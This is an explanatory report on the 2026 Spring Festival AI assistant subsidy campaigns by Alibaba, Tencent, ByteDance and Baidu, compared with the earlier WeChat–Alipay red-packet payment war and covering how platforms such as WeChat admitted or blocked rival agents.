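In 2015 Alipay let users create red packets in its own app and share them through WeChat, but WeChat blocked them within 12 hours. Tencent, WeChat's owner, said the packets posed a security threat. Alipay turned to Weibo, a social network partly owned by Alibaba, and promised about $95 million in cash and several billion yuan in coupons. Chinese internet companies together offered more than 7 billion yuan in cash and coupons that season, China Daily reported in February 2015. The AI giveaways of 2026 were therefore not unusually large compared with those of the payment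 war. In 2016 Alibaba outbid Tencent for the Spring Festival Gala, and Alipay gave away 800 million yuan during the show.

Tencent's share of mobile payment rose from 4% before the first campaign to 10% a year later, when Alipay had 82.6%, according to iResearch figures cited by Girault. IMD's *From Singles Day to WeChat's Red Envelopes* gives nearly the same shares for 2014, though for online payment as a whole. Tencent gained fastest after the 2015 Gala. During that year, its share grew from 11% to 20% and Alipay's fell from 82% to 68%, according to figures collected by Yuan and colleagues. By 2019, Tencent had 39.5% and Alipay 54.5%.

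Red packets probably explain much of this shift, but not all of it. WeChat had hundreds of millions of users who opened it for other reasons, and Tencent had invested in companies such as the taxi app Didi, where people could use their newly linked cards. Experts at the time did not expect such a large change. China Trade News wrote in February 2015 that red packets would help each company where it was weak but were unlikely to alter the balance of the market, yet Tencent's share nearly doubled that year.

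Alipay lost its near-monopoly but still did well. The research firm Analysys estimated that mobile payments grew sixfold in 2014, so Alipay could handle many more payments with a smaller share. Alipay and Tencent together still held 94% of the market in 2019.

### "Pearl Harbor" and an earlier Midway

Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, is widely credited with calling WeChat's 2014 campaign a "Pearl Harbor" attack on Alipay. China Trade News attributed the phrase to him on 5 February 2015, Girault did so two weeks later, and IMD's *The red envelope war in 2018* (2018) repeated it. None of these sources includes where or when he said it, and his exact words remain uncertain. The attribution is probably right, since newspapers printed it while Ma was Alibaba's chairman and could have denied it.

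The China Trade News article also described Alipay's 2015 campaign as an attempt to win the "Battle of Midway" after the previous year's Pearl Harbor. The analyst whom Semafor quoted in 2026 was therefore using a comparison that Chinese business writers had applied to red packets eleven years earlier.

The earlier red-packet contest that was likened to Midway decided very little. Tencent had the more successful holiday in 2015, Alipay took over the Gala for the next two years, and the two companies still shared the market in 2019. Pearl Harbor was the better comparison, because Alipay was caught by surprise but had the resources to recover.

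### What later Gala sponsors kept

Alipay sponsored the Gala's red packets in 2016 and 2017, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in 2018 and Baidu in 2019 (Jenny Chan, 2019, *How Baidu went all out for its Spring Gala red-packet sponsorship*). The video app Kuaishou followed in 2020, Douyin in 2021 and the online retailer JD.com in 2022. These companies had different aims, and there is little public information about how many of their new users stayed.

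Alipay wanted a social network like WeChat's. In its game, users collected five virtual cards, swapping with friends for the ones they lacked, and those who completed the set shared a prize. IMD reported that the game led to 1.1 billion new friend connections. The game became a tradition, and Finet (2019) reported that 450 million people played it in 2019. Yet in 2018 IMD still described Alibaba as eager to build its own social platform. People had added each other on Alipay to complete their sets, but evidently kept chatting on WeChat.

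WeChat's users provide the best evidence that a holiday habit can last. Tencent stopped giving away money through WeChat at the 2017 holiday, according to Finet, though it later ran promotions for shop payments. On New Year's Eve that year, users still sent each other 14.2 billion packets of their own money, over 75% more than the year before.

Baidu's 2019 campaign is a closer precedent for 2026 because it promoted a search app, and Baidu had neither a strong payment business nor a social network to retain new users. Jenny Chan reported that Baidu's daily users rose by 87% over eight days. On the night of the Gala they reached 300 million, and demand crashed the Xiaomi and Huawei app stores, according to China Internet Watch (2019). These figures imply that Baidu began with about 160 million daily users and gained 140 million.

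China Internet Watch puts Baidu's giveaway at 1.2 billion yuan, while *Baidu Gifted USD133 Million in Chinese New Year* (Liao, 2019) puts it at 900 million. Baidu therefore spent between 6 and 9 yuan for each extra daily user at the peak. That would have been a bargain if most of those users had stayed, but Baidu does not appear to have published a retention figure.

Indirect evidence suggests that Baidu did not keep the 140 million new daily users it had gained. A broker's report from late May 2019, *2018年及2019Q1互联网中概股业绩总结* (2019), described Baidu's user growth as slowing and noted that its shares had fallen 28% since the start of the year. An analyst would hardly have written this if Baidu had just kept that many new users. The report also recorded a first-quarter net loss of 327 million yuan, but this is weaker evidence because the giveaway fell in the same quarter and was larger than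 the loss.

Taxi apps had already run into the same problem. Didi and its rival Kuaidi attracted users quickly with subsidies in 2014, but some left when the companies reduced the subsidies. According to China Trade News, Analysys concluded that the companies then brought subsidies back mainly to regain those users.

### 2014 and 2026 compared

The 2026 campaigns offered the same kind of reward during the same holiday as WeChat's first red packets, but differed in most of the details that had made those packets successful.

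| | WeChat red packets, 2014 | AI assistants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the gift required | A linked bank card, to send packets or withdraw money | Using an app to enter a draw, try an AI feature or place an order |
| How use spread | Users sent their own money to friends and groups | Companies paid users, and some encouraged them to share links |
| What remained afterwards | A linked card and often some money in the wallet | An installed app and, with Qwen, a connection to Alibaba's shops and Alipay |
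| Whether people could use rivals too | Yes, WeChat Pay and Alipay worked on the same phone | Yes, all four assistants were free |
| What further use cost the company | Bank fees, part of which Tencent later passed on | Computing for every request |

In 2014, linking a card took some effort, but people did it once and benefited for years. Many of the tasks in 2026 had no similar lasting benefit. For example, Tencent suggested using Yuanbao to estimate the calories in a New Year feast. Someone could do that, enter the draw and have no more reason to open Yuanbao than before.

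Alibaba's vouchers came closer to WeChat's 2014 red packets, because people had to place an order through Qwen, which taught them how. But most Chinese consumers already had a mobile wallet by 2026. Alibaba could rely on Alipay to make the first order easy, an advantage WeChat Pay lacked in 2014. But customers who stopped using Qwen could still pay with Alipay elsewhere.

People also welcomed the earlier WeChat packets as presents but treated Yuanbao's 2026 packets as advertising. A WeChat packet came from a friend or an aunt and carried that person's money. In 2026, links announcing that someone had "sent you a cash red envelope" from Yuanbao filled WeChat groups, and some groups expelled members for posting them, according to *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent's Great AI Expectations* (Ma Jinnan, 2026).

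No company had an exclusive hold on users in either period. People in 2014 could keep Alipay and add WeChat Pay, and judging by the market shares, many probably did. The payment war is therefore a poor precedent for one assistant taking everything, and a better one for a market where two companies win large shares and the third gets very little. If the assistant market develops that way, the four companies in 2026 had good reason to fear falling behind, even if none could expect to win outright.

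WeChat Pay's success was expensive too. Tencent (2016) disclosed that bank charges on transfers between users cost it more than 300 million yuan in January 2016 alone, after subtracting what users paid. From March that year, it dropped its transfer fee and charged people who withdrew more than a certain total to their bank accounts. The change recovered some of the cost and gave people a reason to leave money in WeChat and spend it there. A company that runs an AI assistant has a harder problem, because it also pays to answer the many questions that lead to no purchase or advertisement.

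### Could Tencent repeat its success?

When Pony Ma said he hoped to recreate the red-packet moment of "11 years ago", he was referring to the 2015 Gala. Wu, a reporter for the Securities Times, called that evening WeChat Pay's "Normandy landing". EyeShenzhen (2026) pointed out that Tencent began testing Yuanbao's group chats on 26 January 2026, exactly 12 years after WeChat's red packets first appeared.

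In 2026, however, ByteDance had the deal with the Gala. Tencent was offering 1 billion yuan, up from 500 million in 2015, but without the broadcast that had brought it so many users. In the same speech, Ma told staff that Tencent's style was to advance steadily, which fits awkwardly with such a large giveaway. Ma Jinnan thought the campaign looked rushed and saw it as a reaction to ByteDance's Gala deal.

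Ma Jinnan's main objection was that WeChat's red packets had been the entry point to a whole payment system. People could spend the money in shops or send it on, and their friends were already in the app. Yuanbao was mainly a tool for answering questions, and using its new group chats meant moving conversations out of WeChat. According to Ma Jinnan, subsidies can change where people shop or order food, because each buyer decides separately, but they cannot move a network of relationships.

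This argument is persuasive against Yuanbao, and Alipay's card game supports it, but it is much weaker against Qwen. Ordering a drink is the kind of individual purchase that Ma Jinnan thought a subsidy could influence, so the 2014 precedent fits Alibaba's campaign better than Tencent's, although Tencent set it.

The case for the parallel depends on the jobs people do during the holiday, such as arranging travel, planning meals, coordinating relatives and sending greetings. Most of these take several steps. The newsletter AI Proem argued in *The Spring Festival Gala Is China's AI Super Bowl* that a product which turned this "holiday chaos into a habit" would keep people's attention afterwards. Booking someone's train and ordering the family dinner would prove an assistant's usefulness, which a lucky draw could not do.

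The early figures from 2014 are also a reason not to dismiss such campaigns too quickly. Xiang noted that 4.82 million participants seemed few to people who had hoped for a rush of new payment users, and a year later China Trade News still expected little change in the market. Tencent needed another holiday, the Gala and many more places to pay before the habit was established. To repeat this with an assistant, a company would have to keep giving people reasons to use it long after the red packets ran out.

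## How each campaign tied the reward to using the assistant

To get Alibaba's gift, people had to order something through Qwen. Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu mostly asked them to try a feature or enter a draw. Only Alibaba's campaign gave people practice in buying through an agent, the habit a gateway would depend on. The campaign also had the most steps, and so the most places where it could fail.

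| Assistant | What people did | What they could get |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Ordered a drink in the chat, and later a ticket or hotel room | 25-yuan vouchers, with more for inviting friends |
| Yuanbao | Entered draws, with extra entries for AI tasks | Cash, up to about 10,000 yuan in one packet |
| Doubao | Logged in during the Gala, made avatars and greetings, and entered draws | Cash, up to about 8,900 yuan, or prizes such as robots |
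| Ernie | Used AI features inside Baidu's search app | Part of a 500-million-yuan pool |

### How Qwen delivered a cup of milk tea

Alibaba had Qwen's ordering system working three weeks before it gave away any drinks. When the company presented the system on 15 January, vice president Wu Jia asked Qwen for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain. Qwen placed the order, applied the discounts and completed the payment inside the chat, and the tea arrived soon afterwards (Alibaba, 2026).

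Most users wanted only one cup. Their order went like this:

1. The user linked Qwen to a Taobao account, which they had to do only once.
2. They typed or spoke a request, such as "Help me order a cup of coffee".
3. Qwen suggested a drink and a delivery address based on the user's location. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem*, tried the coffee request and got an Americano from the chain Luckin Coffee.
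4. The user tapped "Choose it", or picked something else.
5. Qwen sent the order to Taobao Instant Commerce, Alibaba's rapid-delivery service, with any available discounts already applied.
6. The user confirmed the payment, and Alipay took the money.
7. The shop made the drink and a courier delivered it.

Taobao Instant Commerce is a connected service, meaning it gives an assistant a defined interface for searching, ordering and paying. In January, Alipay and its partners had introduced shared rules for such connections, the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol, and Qwen was the first platform to adopt them. Because Qwen, the delivery service and Alipay all belong to Alibaba or its affiliate, Alibaba could connect every step from request to payment without needing an outside platform's cooperation.

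With Qwen, users didn't have to search for a shop, enter an address or look for discounts, but they still chose the drink and approved the payment. Qwen could do less outside food and drink. In January it recommended goods in only some product categories, and people finished buying them on Taobao. When Alibaba later opened the whole Taobao catalogue to Qwen, it described the earlier shopping features as covering "only a handful of trial categories". Milk tea was a sensible choice for the giveaway because it was cheap, popular and one of the few things Qwen could already order from start to finish.

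### The voucher and the surge

From 6 to 12 February, anyone who updated the Qwen app received a 25-yuan voucher accepted at more than 300,000 tea and coffee shops. According to Pekingnology, people could use it only by ordering in Qwen's chat box. Alibaba could have offered the same discount much more easily in Taobao's own app, so it was clearly paying to change how people ordered.

Each successful invitation gave both the user and the invited friend another 25-yuan voucher, up to 21 vouchers (525 yuan) per person. *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026) reports that anyone who invited three friends in one day also entered a draw for prizes worth up to 10,000 yuan. These rewards were for downloads, which are easy to produce in large numbers, but people could use the vouchers only by ordering through the chat.

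Alibaba said people placed 1 million orders within the first three hours, 5 million within five and 10 million within nine. Chen reported the first figure as vouchers handed out, so it may not be a count of orders. If all three figures count orders, the pace reached about 2 million an hour in the fourth and fifth hours, then fell to 1.25 million an hour over the next four. The app was already failing by then, which may explain the drop.

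Alibaba had underestimated demand. A Qwen employee said first-day orders were ten times the forecast, according to 新浪网's *从AI点单到AI买门票、订酒店,千问大免单活动接入飞猪* (2026). *从硅谷到春晚* (2026), a December column for the technology site 钛媒体 by the pseudonymous writer growth_hacker, attributed a figure of 15 times to Wu Jia.

On the first day, users in several parts of China could not open the campaign page, and Alibaba told Chen it was "urgently adding resources". The trouble continued through the weekend, and on Sunday 8 February Qwen's account on the social network Weibo announced that the system was overloaded. Alibaba temporarily stopped issuing vouchers. Reuters' *Qwen hits capacity* (2026) reported that in repeated tests the next day, Qwen refused every request to buy something, though the wording varied. People who already had vouchers could use them until 28 February.

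This was a worse failure for Alibaba than an ordinary website crash because the company had told people to download Qwen to get things done. For part of the first weekend, Qwen could not place the orders they had come to make. Still, millions of orders went through, so many people also saw the system work.

The shops had less room to adjust. Ten million orders across 300,000 shops averaged only about 33 each, but they were not spread evenly. One owner quoted in RealTime Mandarin's *AI agents compete in Spring Festival marketing push* was too busy to check the numbers but thought orders were several times higher than usual. Many shops closed because they lacked the staff to fill the orders. A courier whose deliveries were all late was disputing the penalties with the delivery platform. A photograph in Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) showed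 couriers queuing outside a milk-tea shop in Zhengzhou.

Alibaba could add computing capacity within days, but tea shops cannot train new staff that quickly. Qwen made ordering easier for customers but did not reduce the work of making and delivering the drinks. If agents become the normal way to order, a promotion in one popular assistant could cause a similar surge at any business it recommends.

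### From tea to tickets

Alibaba had planned a second wave of cash red packets, worth up to 2,888 yuan each, from 13 February. On the 14th it instead announced up to ten more 25-yuan vouchers per person, which were closer to its aim. People could also spend these on film tickets, attractions, hotels and flights. New users received one automatically, and both new and existing users could earn more by inviting friends over the next three days.

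新浪网 gave the example of a user who asks Qwen for a ticket to Hanshan Temple the next day. Qwen finds the ticket through the travel site Fliggy, warns that Saturday will be crowded and suggests going in the morning. This advice may change the user's plan, so Qwen does a little more than take an order. The user then taps a booking card, chooses a ticket and pays with the voucher.

These vouchers lasted until 30 April, and Alibaba promised they would also work for taxis, phone credit and Taobao shopping as it connected those services. Someone with ten vouchers had a reason to come back several times, including after the holiday. That was a better way to build a habit than the first wave, in which a user could collect 21 vouchers and spend them all on tea.

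### What people authorised when they paid

Qwen used AI Pay for the tea orders. This Alipay service, launched in 2025, lets users pay through an agent without leaving the conversation. Alipay also offers it in Luckin Coffee's mini-program and on Rokid smart glasses.

Users kept a good deal of control over payments. In Qwen, a payment went through only after the user explicitly confirmed it. Alipay extended AI Pay to agents from other developers in April. According to Fintech News Hong Kong's *Alipay Enables AI Agents to Make User-Approved Payments* (2026), users must switch the service on, verify their identity and approve each payment separately. They can change or cancel an order before it goes through, and Alipay's compensation programme covers the account.

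In February, people delegated little to the assistants, because the buyer was present throughout and gave final approval for every drink. A later feature lets the AI buy while the shopper is doing something else. The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao* describes a shopper who asks for leggings at a target price and verifies their identity. The AI then tracks the price and places the order when it falls to the target. Each permission covers one purchase.

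Ant Group (2026) said AI Pay passed 100 million users on 23 February and handled more than 120 million transactions from 5 to 11 February. China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) gave the transaction figure as the total for the whole month, but Ant's statement is the better source. Alibaba counted slightly more than 120 million Qwen orders from 6 to 11 February. Because the two totals are so close, Qwen's vouchers probably produced almost all of AI Pay's transactions that week.

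The 100 million users are weaker evidence of a new payment habit than they seem, since someone who paid for a single cup would presumably count. But a very large number of people had completed the set-up. Set-up was also what made WeChat's red packets valuable in 2014, although there it meant linking a first bank card, which was a bigger change than adding a new way to use an Alipay account.

### Yuanbao: draws, tasks and group chats

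Tencent's campaign was mainly a lottery. Users entered cash draws in Yuanbao and could earn extra entries by completing AI tasks or inviting friends. The tasks included asking Yuanbao to check a health rumour forwarded by an older relative and to organise a film night for people in different places. These tasks were well chosen because a family might want help with them during the holiday.

Tencent counted 3.6 billion draw entries and a little over 1 billion tasks, or between three and four entries for every task. According to growth_hacker, people had to exchange a few messages with the AI before they could collect a red packet, whereas Pekingnology described the tasks as a way to get additional entries. Either way, most draws did not involve a separate task. Caixin described the billion as AI-generated items rather than tasks, which suggests that one picture or short text may have been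 enough to count as a task.

The other part of the campaign was Yuanbao Pai, the group chats that Tencent had begun testing in January. A user starts a group and invites friends from WeChat, and Yuanbao joins as a participant. Anyone can mention it by name to check a claim or get ideas for a trip. Everyone sees the reply, which is useful when relatives are planning a journey, because they can object to the suggestions in the same place. The group chats could teach people to use an assistant together, which none of the other campaigns tried to do.

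But people could enter the draws without joining a Yuanbao group chat. The invitations also spread so fast that WeChat restricted Yuanbao's links, and Tencent had to switch to passwords that users copied into the app. Tencent's developers released 159 new features in 21 days to keep up. A steadier campaign might have given people more time to find out what the group chats were for.

### Doubao on Gala night

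ByteDance used Doubao in two ways during the Spring Festival Gala. One was behind the scenes, where its models translated lyrics, supplied background information and helped create the stage visuals. Viewers did not take part in this, so it served as advertising for the technology.

The hosts also invited people to open Doubao on their phones, where they could turn a photo into a festive avatar, make a greeting or a short video, and enter draws for cash and prizes. Users made more than 50 million avatars and 100 million greetings, according to Caixin. Doubao did part of the work of sending New Year greetings, which is a real chore but one that people do only once a year.

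ByteDance reported 1.9 billion AI interactions on the day of the broadcast. Michigan Public, citing QuestMobile, put daily users at more than 144 million, which works out to about 13 interactions per user. The avatars and greetings make up about 8% of the total if each took one interaction. The rest could include questions, repeated attempts at a picture and perhaps the draws themselves, so the total is better evidence of heavy use than of how many useful things people did.

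Demand peaked at 63.3 billion tokens in one minute, just after a host invited viewers to take part. A token is a small piece of data, such as a word or part of a word, that an AI model reads or produces. 央视财经's *今年双11流行囤Token 半小时卖出约2万亿* (2026) called tokens the fuel of AI, since a model uses them whenever it reads a document, writes a passage, makes a picture or edits a video. A video can take far more tokens than a one-line greeting, so the peak measures the load on ByteDance's computers rather than the number of people taking part.

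Pekingnology noted that the peak was slightly more than ten times OpenAI's average API throughput, the traffic from outside developers who use its models. The comparison favours ByteDance because it sets one exceptional minute against an average and leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. The peak was still an impressive technical result. ByteDance knew the date and rough hour of the demand and had time to prepare. On 6 February, a much smaller audience overwhelmed Alibaba's Qwen, partly because Alibaba's forecast was so far off.

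### Ernie inside the search app

Baidu rewarded people for using features such as photo search and AI video creation in its main app. Ernie was the easiest of the four assistants to try because people did not need to install anything, and many had probably opened the app to search for something else. But its monthly user count includes people who tapped a button in a search app and may not have meant to choose an assistant. That makes it hard to compare with the counts for Doubao and Qwen, whose users have generally opened an app made for the assistant.

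Baidu's growth claim is hard to reconcile with Ernie's earlier user count. According to Caixin's summary of the subsidy war, Baidu announced on 10 February that Ernie's monthly users had quadrupled since the campaign began. Ernie reportedly had more than 200 million before the holiday. Four times that would be over 800 million, more than the roughly 700 million people who use Baidu's whole search app. Baidu must have started from a smaller base or counted something different.

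Caixin also reported that use of Ernie's image generation rose 50-fold and video generation 40-fold. Baidu was paying people to use these features, among others, and the increases could look large only because few people had used them before. The increases show that the rewards drew attention to the tools, but they are little help in judging whether people would use Ernie for tasks that mattered to them.

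### Which campaigns taught people to delegate

In the 钛媒体 column, growth_hacker distinguishes an action a company can easily buy from the behaviour it wants. Chinese banks, for example, set staff targets for opening private pension accounts, and middlemen began selling new accounts for about 100 yuan each. Only about 22% of the people who opened an account paid into it. A company can check for this problem by measuring how many people go on to do what it wanted, and whether those who completed the rewarded step stay longer than those who did not.

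By this standard, entering a draw in Yuanbao was an action. Tencent wanted people to rely on Yuanbao for answers and conversation, but someone could tap through a draw without using it for either. The AI tasks and group chats came closer to that kind of use, though people could do the tasks just to get another draw.

Doubao and Ernie gave people practice in asking an AI to make something. For a grandparent who had never written a prompt, that may have been the most important lesson of the holiday, but it is different from letting an agent buy something from a shop. Doubao was already many people's daily assistant, so ByteDance had less need to teach the basics and could use the Gala to widen its audience.

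Of the four, only Qwen required users to delegate a task to earn the main reward. Users learned a limited form of delegation, since they still chose the item and approved the payment, but it covered a complete purchase. Even on Qwen, orders were a small share of requests. 崔 (2026), in *AI购物时代开启!千问6天AI订单量破1.2亿单*, reported 4.1 billion requests beginning "Qwen, help me" in the first six days, or about 34 for every completed order. Some were for New Year couplets, slides, homework and translations. Others were probably repeated attempts to buy tea while the system was overloaded.

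### Did the free drinks show demand for agents?

There is a lot of evidence that people wanted the tea and would have ordered it in any way Alibaba asked. The 3 billion yuan that Alibaba pledged would pay for 120 million vouchers at their full value of 25 yuan, about the number of orders in the first six days. The match is partly a coincidence, because many drinks cost less than 25 yuan and later vouchers also needed funding, but it suggests that few people were ordering at their own expense.

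Drinks also made up about half of all orders, if each order was for one cup. *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (eHangzhou, 2026) reports that users bought 55 million cups of milk tea, 35.16 million of fruit tea and 11.38 million of coffee over the holiday. Li Hao, the courier who took a free tea and went back to Doubao, fits the sceptic's view.

Alibaba's best reply is that the vouchers were meant to teach people how to order, and demand would have to follow. People are unlikely to want a service they have never tried, and trying Qwen meant linking accounts and trusting a chatbot with a payment. A free drink made the first attempt low-risk, because a mistake would lose them only a cup of tea. *Qwen App’s CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* (Wang, 2026) reports that 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase of any kind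 through Qwen. They were a tiny share of its customers, but the chat may have removed a real obstacle for them, since years of discounts had not drawn them to ordinary shopping apps.

The travel bookings are stronger evidence, because these customers were trusting an agent with a significant amount of their own money. China Daily reported that AI-generated orders on Fliggy rose more than eightfold from before the holiday. The average air ticket cost over 700 yuan and the average hotel room nearly 300 yuan a night, so a 25-yuan voucher would have covered less than 4% of the ticket or about 8% of a night's stay.

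That still doesn't prove they preferred the agent. Some of Fliggy's travel partners offered Qwen users further discounts of up to 300 yuan per order. The starting numbers may also have been small, and "AI-generated" may include orders from tools other than Qwen. But most of these travellers probably needed a ticket anyway, so the voucher affected where they booked more than whether they travelled, and they were willing to book through an agent for a fairly small saving.

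The surge in drink orders showed that Alibaba could get people to order through Qwen and that the system could usually complete the orders, but it could not show how many people would order at full price.

Alibaba could have learned more by withholding vouchers from a random group of users. The columnist growth_hacker recommends leaving out about 5% and comparing the two groups a month or two after the rewards end. Invitations would have complicated the test, since friends could pass vouchers to people in the group without them. Alibaba could have reduced this problem by assigning whole towns instead of individuals. ByteDance could not have set up a similar comparison on Gala night, because the whole country was watching the same programme.

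## Who can let an assistant in or shut it out

Qwen could sell milk tea in February because Alibaba and its affiliate ran the chat app, the delivery service and the wallet. To serve as a gateway, an assistant needs access to many more services. People in China also message on WeChat, order dinner through Meituan and hail cars through Didi, and an assistant that cannot use those services can help with only some of their daily tasks. The owners of such services can limit what another company's assistant does, however many people have downloaded it.

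### Three ways to reach a shop

An assistant can most easily use its own company's services. Qwen is linked to Taobao and Alipay. Michigan Public described Doubao working inside Douyin, where people can message it like a friend, and Yuanbao connected to WeChat Pay. These links don't require a rival's agreement, and if an order goes wrong, the company can usually fix it itself. But the customer gets only what that company sells or hosts.

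With a connected service, the assistant sends an outside firm's interface a structured request, such as an order for two coffees delivered to a given address, and gets back a price and a confirmation. Both companies have to agree to the connection, and either can later change the terms or leave. The outside firm gets orders but may lose direct contact with its customers.

A screen-operating agent needs no interface. It takes an image of the screen, works out which button to press, sends the phone a tap and then checks the new screen. In principle it can use any app a person can use, even if the app's owner objects, but it is slower and more expensive to run. *封了自家元宝，微信AI亲自下场* (散落拾获, 2026) cites an estimate of tens of thousands of tokens for each operation, far more than an interface call needs.

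| Route | Who must agree | What can go wrong | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own services, such as Qwen with Taobao | The user | The choice is narrow, and the owner can favour its own shops | The assistant's owner |
| Connected services, such as Didi in WeChat | The user, the outside firm and the assistant's owner | Either company changes the terms or withdraws | The outside firm, if it comes to depend on the assistant for customers |
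| Screen operation, such as the Doubao phone | The user and, for deep access, the phone maker | The app blocks the agent, or the agent taps the wrong thing | The user, who can lose money or access to an account |

Companies can also combine these routes. According to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026), Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones mainly use interfaces that the 200 leading apps have granted, and Samsung is developing screen operation as a fallback.

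### The Doubao phone

ByteDance tried screen operation first, two months before the holiday giveaways. On 1 December 2025 it launched its phone assistant on the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan phone made by ZTE. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) described a demonstration in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurants. The assistant could operate Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo and Trip.com as well as ByteDance's own apps.

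Doubao relied on a permission called INJECT_EVENTS. Phone makers normally keep it for their own system software, but ZTE had granted it to Doubao. The permission lets the assistant read what is on the screen and simulate touches (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*). To an app, the simulated touches look much like a person's taps.

Within days, users reported that WeChat warned of an abnormal login environment and logged them out when they ran it through the assistant. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank displayed messages asking users to turn the assistant off before continuing. By 6 December, Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and the ticket seller Damai were reportedly also refusing logins, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025).

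WeChat denied taking deliberate action and suggested that the phone had set off its existing security controls. That is plausible, since software designed to catch bots would probably catch Doubao. Tencent could still have made an exception, but it had little reason to do so for a competitor.

ByteDance gave way quickly. On 3 December it said that the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent and would not make payments or verify anyone's identity. It then switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat, according to a summary that Caixin labels as AI-generated. Techedt (2025) reported that ByteDance issued a further statement on 6 December, stopping the assistant from collecting the rewards that apps give for daily activity, suspending its use of banking and payment apps, and restricting it in competitive games. The assistant could still do a lot on the phone, but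 it could no longer operate the country's main messaging app and was much less useful for shopping.

Resale prices give a rough idea of how buyers reacted. The phone's list price was $486, and resellers were getting $907 on 11 December but only $681 three days later. Pandaily's *Price Crash for Doubao AI Phone* attributed the fall to the restrictions. The lower price was still 40% above list, which suggests some buyers wanted the phone despite the restrictions, although ByteDance and ZTE had released so few that scarcity probably explains part of the premium.

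Phone makers were another obstacle. Caixin's summary reported that ByteDance had approached several, and that most refused to give Doubao the deep access it needed. An Oppo executive said the company preferred to develop its own way for users to interact with AI. The phone makers also had many users of their own assistants to protect. In September 2025, the built-in assistants of China's six largest phone makers had 535 million users, compared with 287 million for standalone AI apps. ZTE had only a small share of the phone market, so it had less to lose by letting ByteDance in.

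### WeChat blocks Yuanbao's red-packet links

Tencent had restricted outside services on WeChat long before the Doubao phone. It blocked Alipay's red packets in 2015 and links to Alibaba's and ByteDance's office apps in 2020. In 2017 it reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that suggested restaurants based on people's WeChat conversations. Its rules sometimes affected its own products. Before the 2018 holiday, WeChat stopped several platforms from using red packets to get people to share posts. *WeChat Bans Share-to-Moments by Other Platforms Over Spring Festival* (Dou, 2018) lists Tencent's own sports site among those platforms.

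In February 2026 WeChat applied the rule to Yuanbao, in the middle of Tencent's billion-yuan campaign. Each time someone claimed a red packet through a user's link, that user got another draw, up to a limit of 30, so people had a good reason to post their links in every group they belonged to. *微信封禁自家"兄弟"红包，打的什么牌？* (刺猬公社, 2026) quotes WeChat's statement, issued at 10:26 a.m. on 4 February. WeChat said that users had complained, and that the campaign was using tasks and red packets to induce people to share links frequently in groups, which it said disrupted the platform and harassed users. It stopped the links from opening directly in WeChat.

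Yuanbao replied within about 15 minutes that it was urgently changing how sharing worked. It switched to passwords, which were strings of text that a user had to copy from Yuanbao and paste into a chat. The recipient then had to copy the text and open Yuanbao to claim the packet. Previously, one tap had been enough. The change was a particular problem for people who had never installed Yuanbao, because they now received a line of text instead of a page that explained the offer.

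Yuanbao and WeChat belong to different business groups within Tencent, which helps explain how WeChat could damage Yuanbao's campaign. 刺猬公社 also repeated an unconfirmed report that on 2 February people inside Tencent had described the packets as essentially different from the induced sharing that WeChat prohibits. If so, WeChat overruled that view two days later. 散落拾获 thought that WeChat would not let any outside AI app, even one from Tencent, exploit its users' relationships.

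WeChat's decision to block Yuanbao's links is good evidence that its spam rules are more than an excuse for blocking rivals. The complaints about the links were real, and the block hurt a Tencent product while Tencent was spending heavily to promote it. But WeChat let the links circulate for three days first, and in that time Yuanbao reached the top of Apple's free app chart.

Qwen soon faced the same restriction. Particle.news' *Qianwen Extends Festival Giveaway to Feb. 28*, an aggregator's summary, reported that WeChat blocked Qwen's links and later stopped people from copying its share codes in chats. Tencent said it applied the rule equally to similar campaigns, which would require WeChat to have treated Yuanbao's passwords the same way as Qwen's codes.

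### Tencent turns WeChat into a contender

Four months later Tencent began letting certain assistants into WeChat. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) cited a report on 4 June that a phone's built-in assistant would be able to send WeChat messages and start voice or video calls. Tencent was working on the feature with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Some Honor phones already had it, so their owners could ask the Yoyo assistant to call a friend on WeChat.

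This was a real change. Only weeks before the Doubao phone appeared, according to Sacks, WeChat users had reported that Tencent might have blocked Huawei's assistant from starting calls. But the change was limited, since Apple's Siri could already send WeChat messages. The new feature gave phone makers a voice command that their customers wanted, but it did not extend to shopping or payments, so Tencent kept control of the parts of WeChat that earn money.

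Tencent kept those parts for its own agent. On 2 June, reports that it was finishing one for WeChat helped raise its market value by about HK$415 billion in a day, though other Chinese technology shares rose too. On 8 June WeChat published guidance for businesses that wanted their mini-programs to work with its AI. According to 熊 (2026), in *AI生态之战打响*, it offered two modes:

- In automatic mode, WeChat analyses the structure of a mini-program's pages so that its AI can understand and operate them. The business has little to do, so Tencent can add many services quickly.
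- In developer mode, the business defines what the AI may ask its service to do. This costs more but suits bookings, purchases and refunds, where a mistake matters more.

In automatic mode, as with Doubao on a phone, an AI works through pages that a business designed for people. The main difference is that a business chooses to connect its mini-program to WeChat's AI, whereas in December ByteDance relied on the user's permission alone. Tencent also controls the app the mini-program runs in, so its agent doesn't have to get past anyone else's security.

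Large companies signed up almost at once. China Economic Review's *WeChat to integrate AI agent for food delivery, ride hailing apps* (2026) named Meituan, Trip.com, Tongcheng Travel and Didi among the first to join the test. 熊 also named JD.com and others. In one example, a user tells WeChat's agent they are going to Shanghai on business tomorrow. The agent searches for flights through Trip.com's mini-program, hotels through Tongcheng's and a car through Didi's, then presents the options together and takes payment through WeChat Pay.

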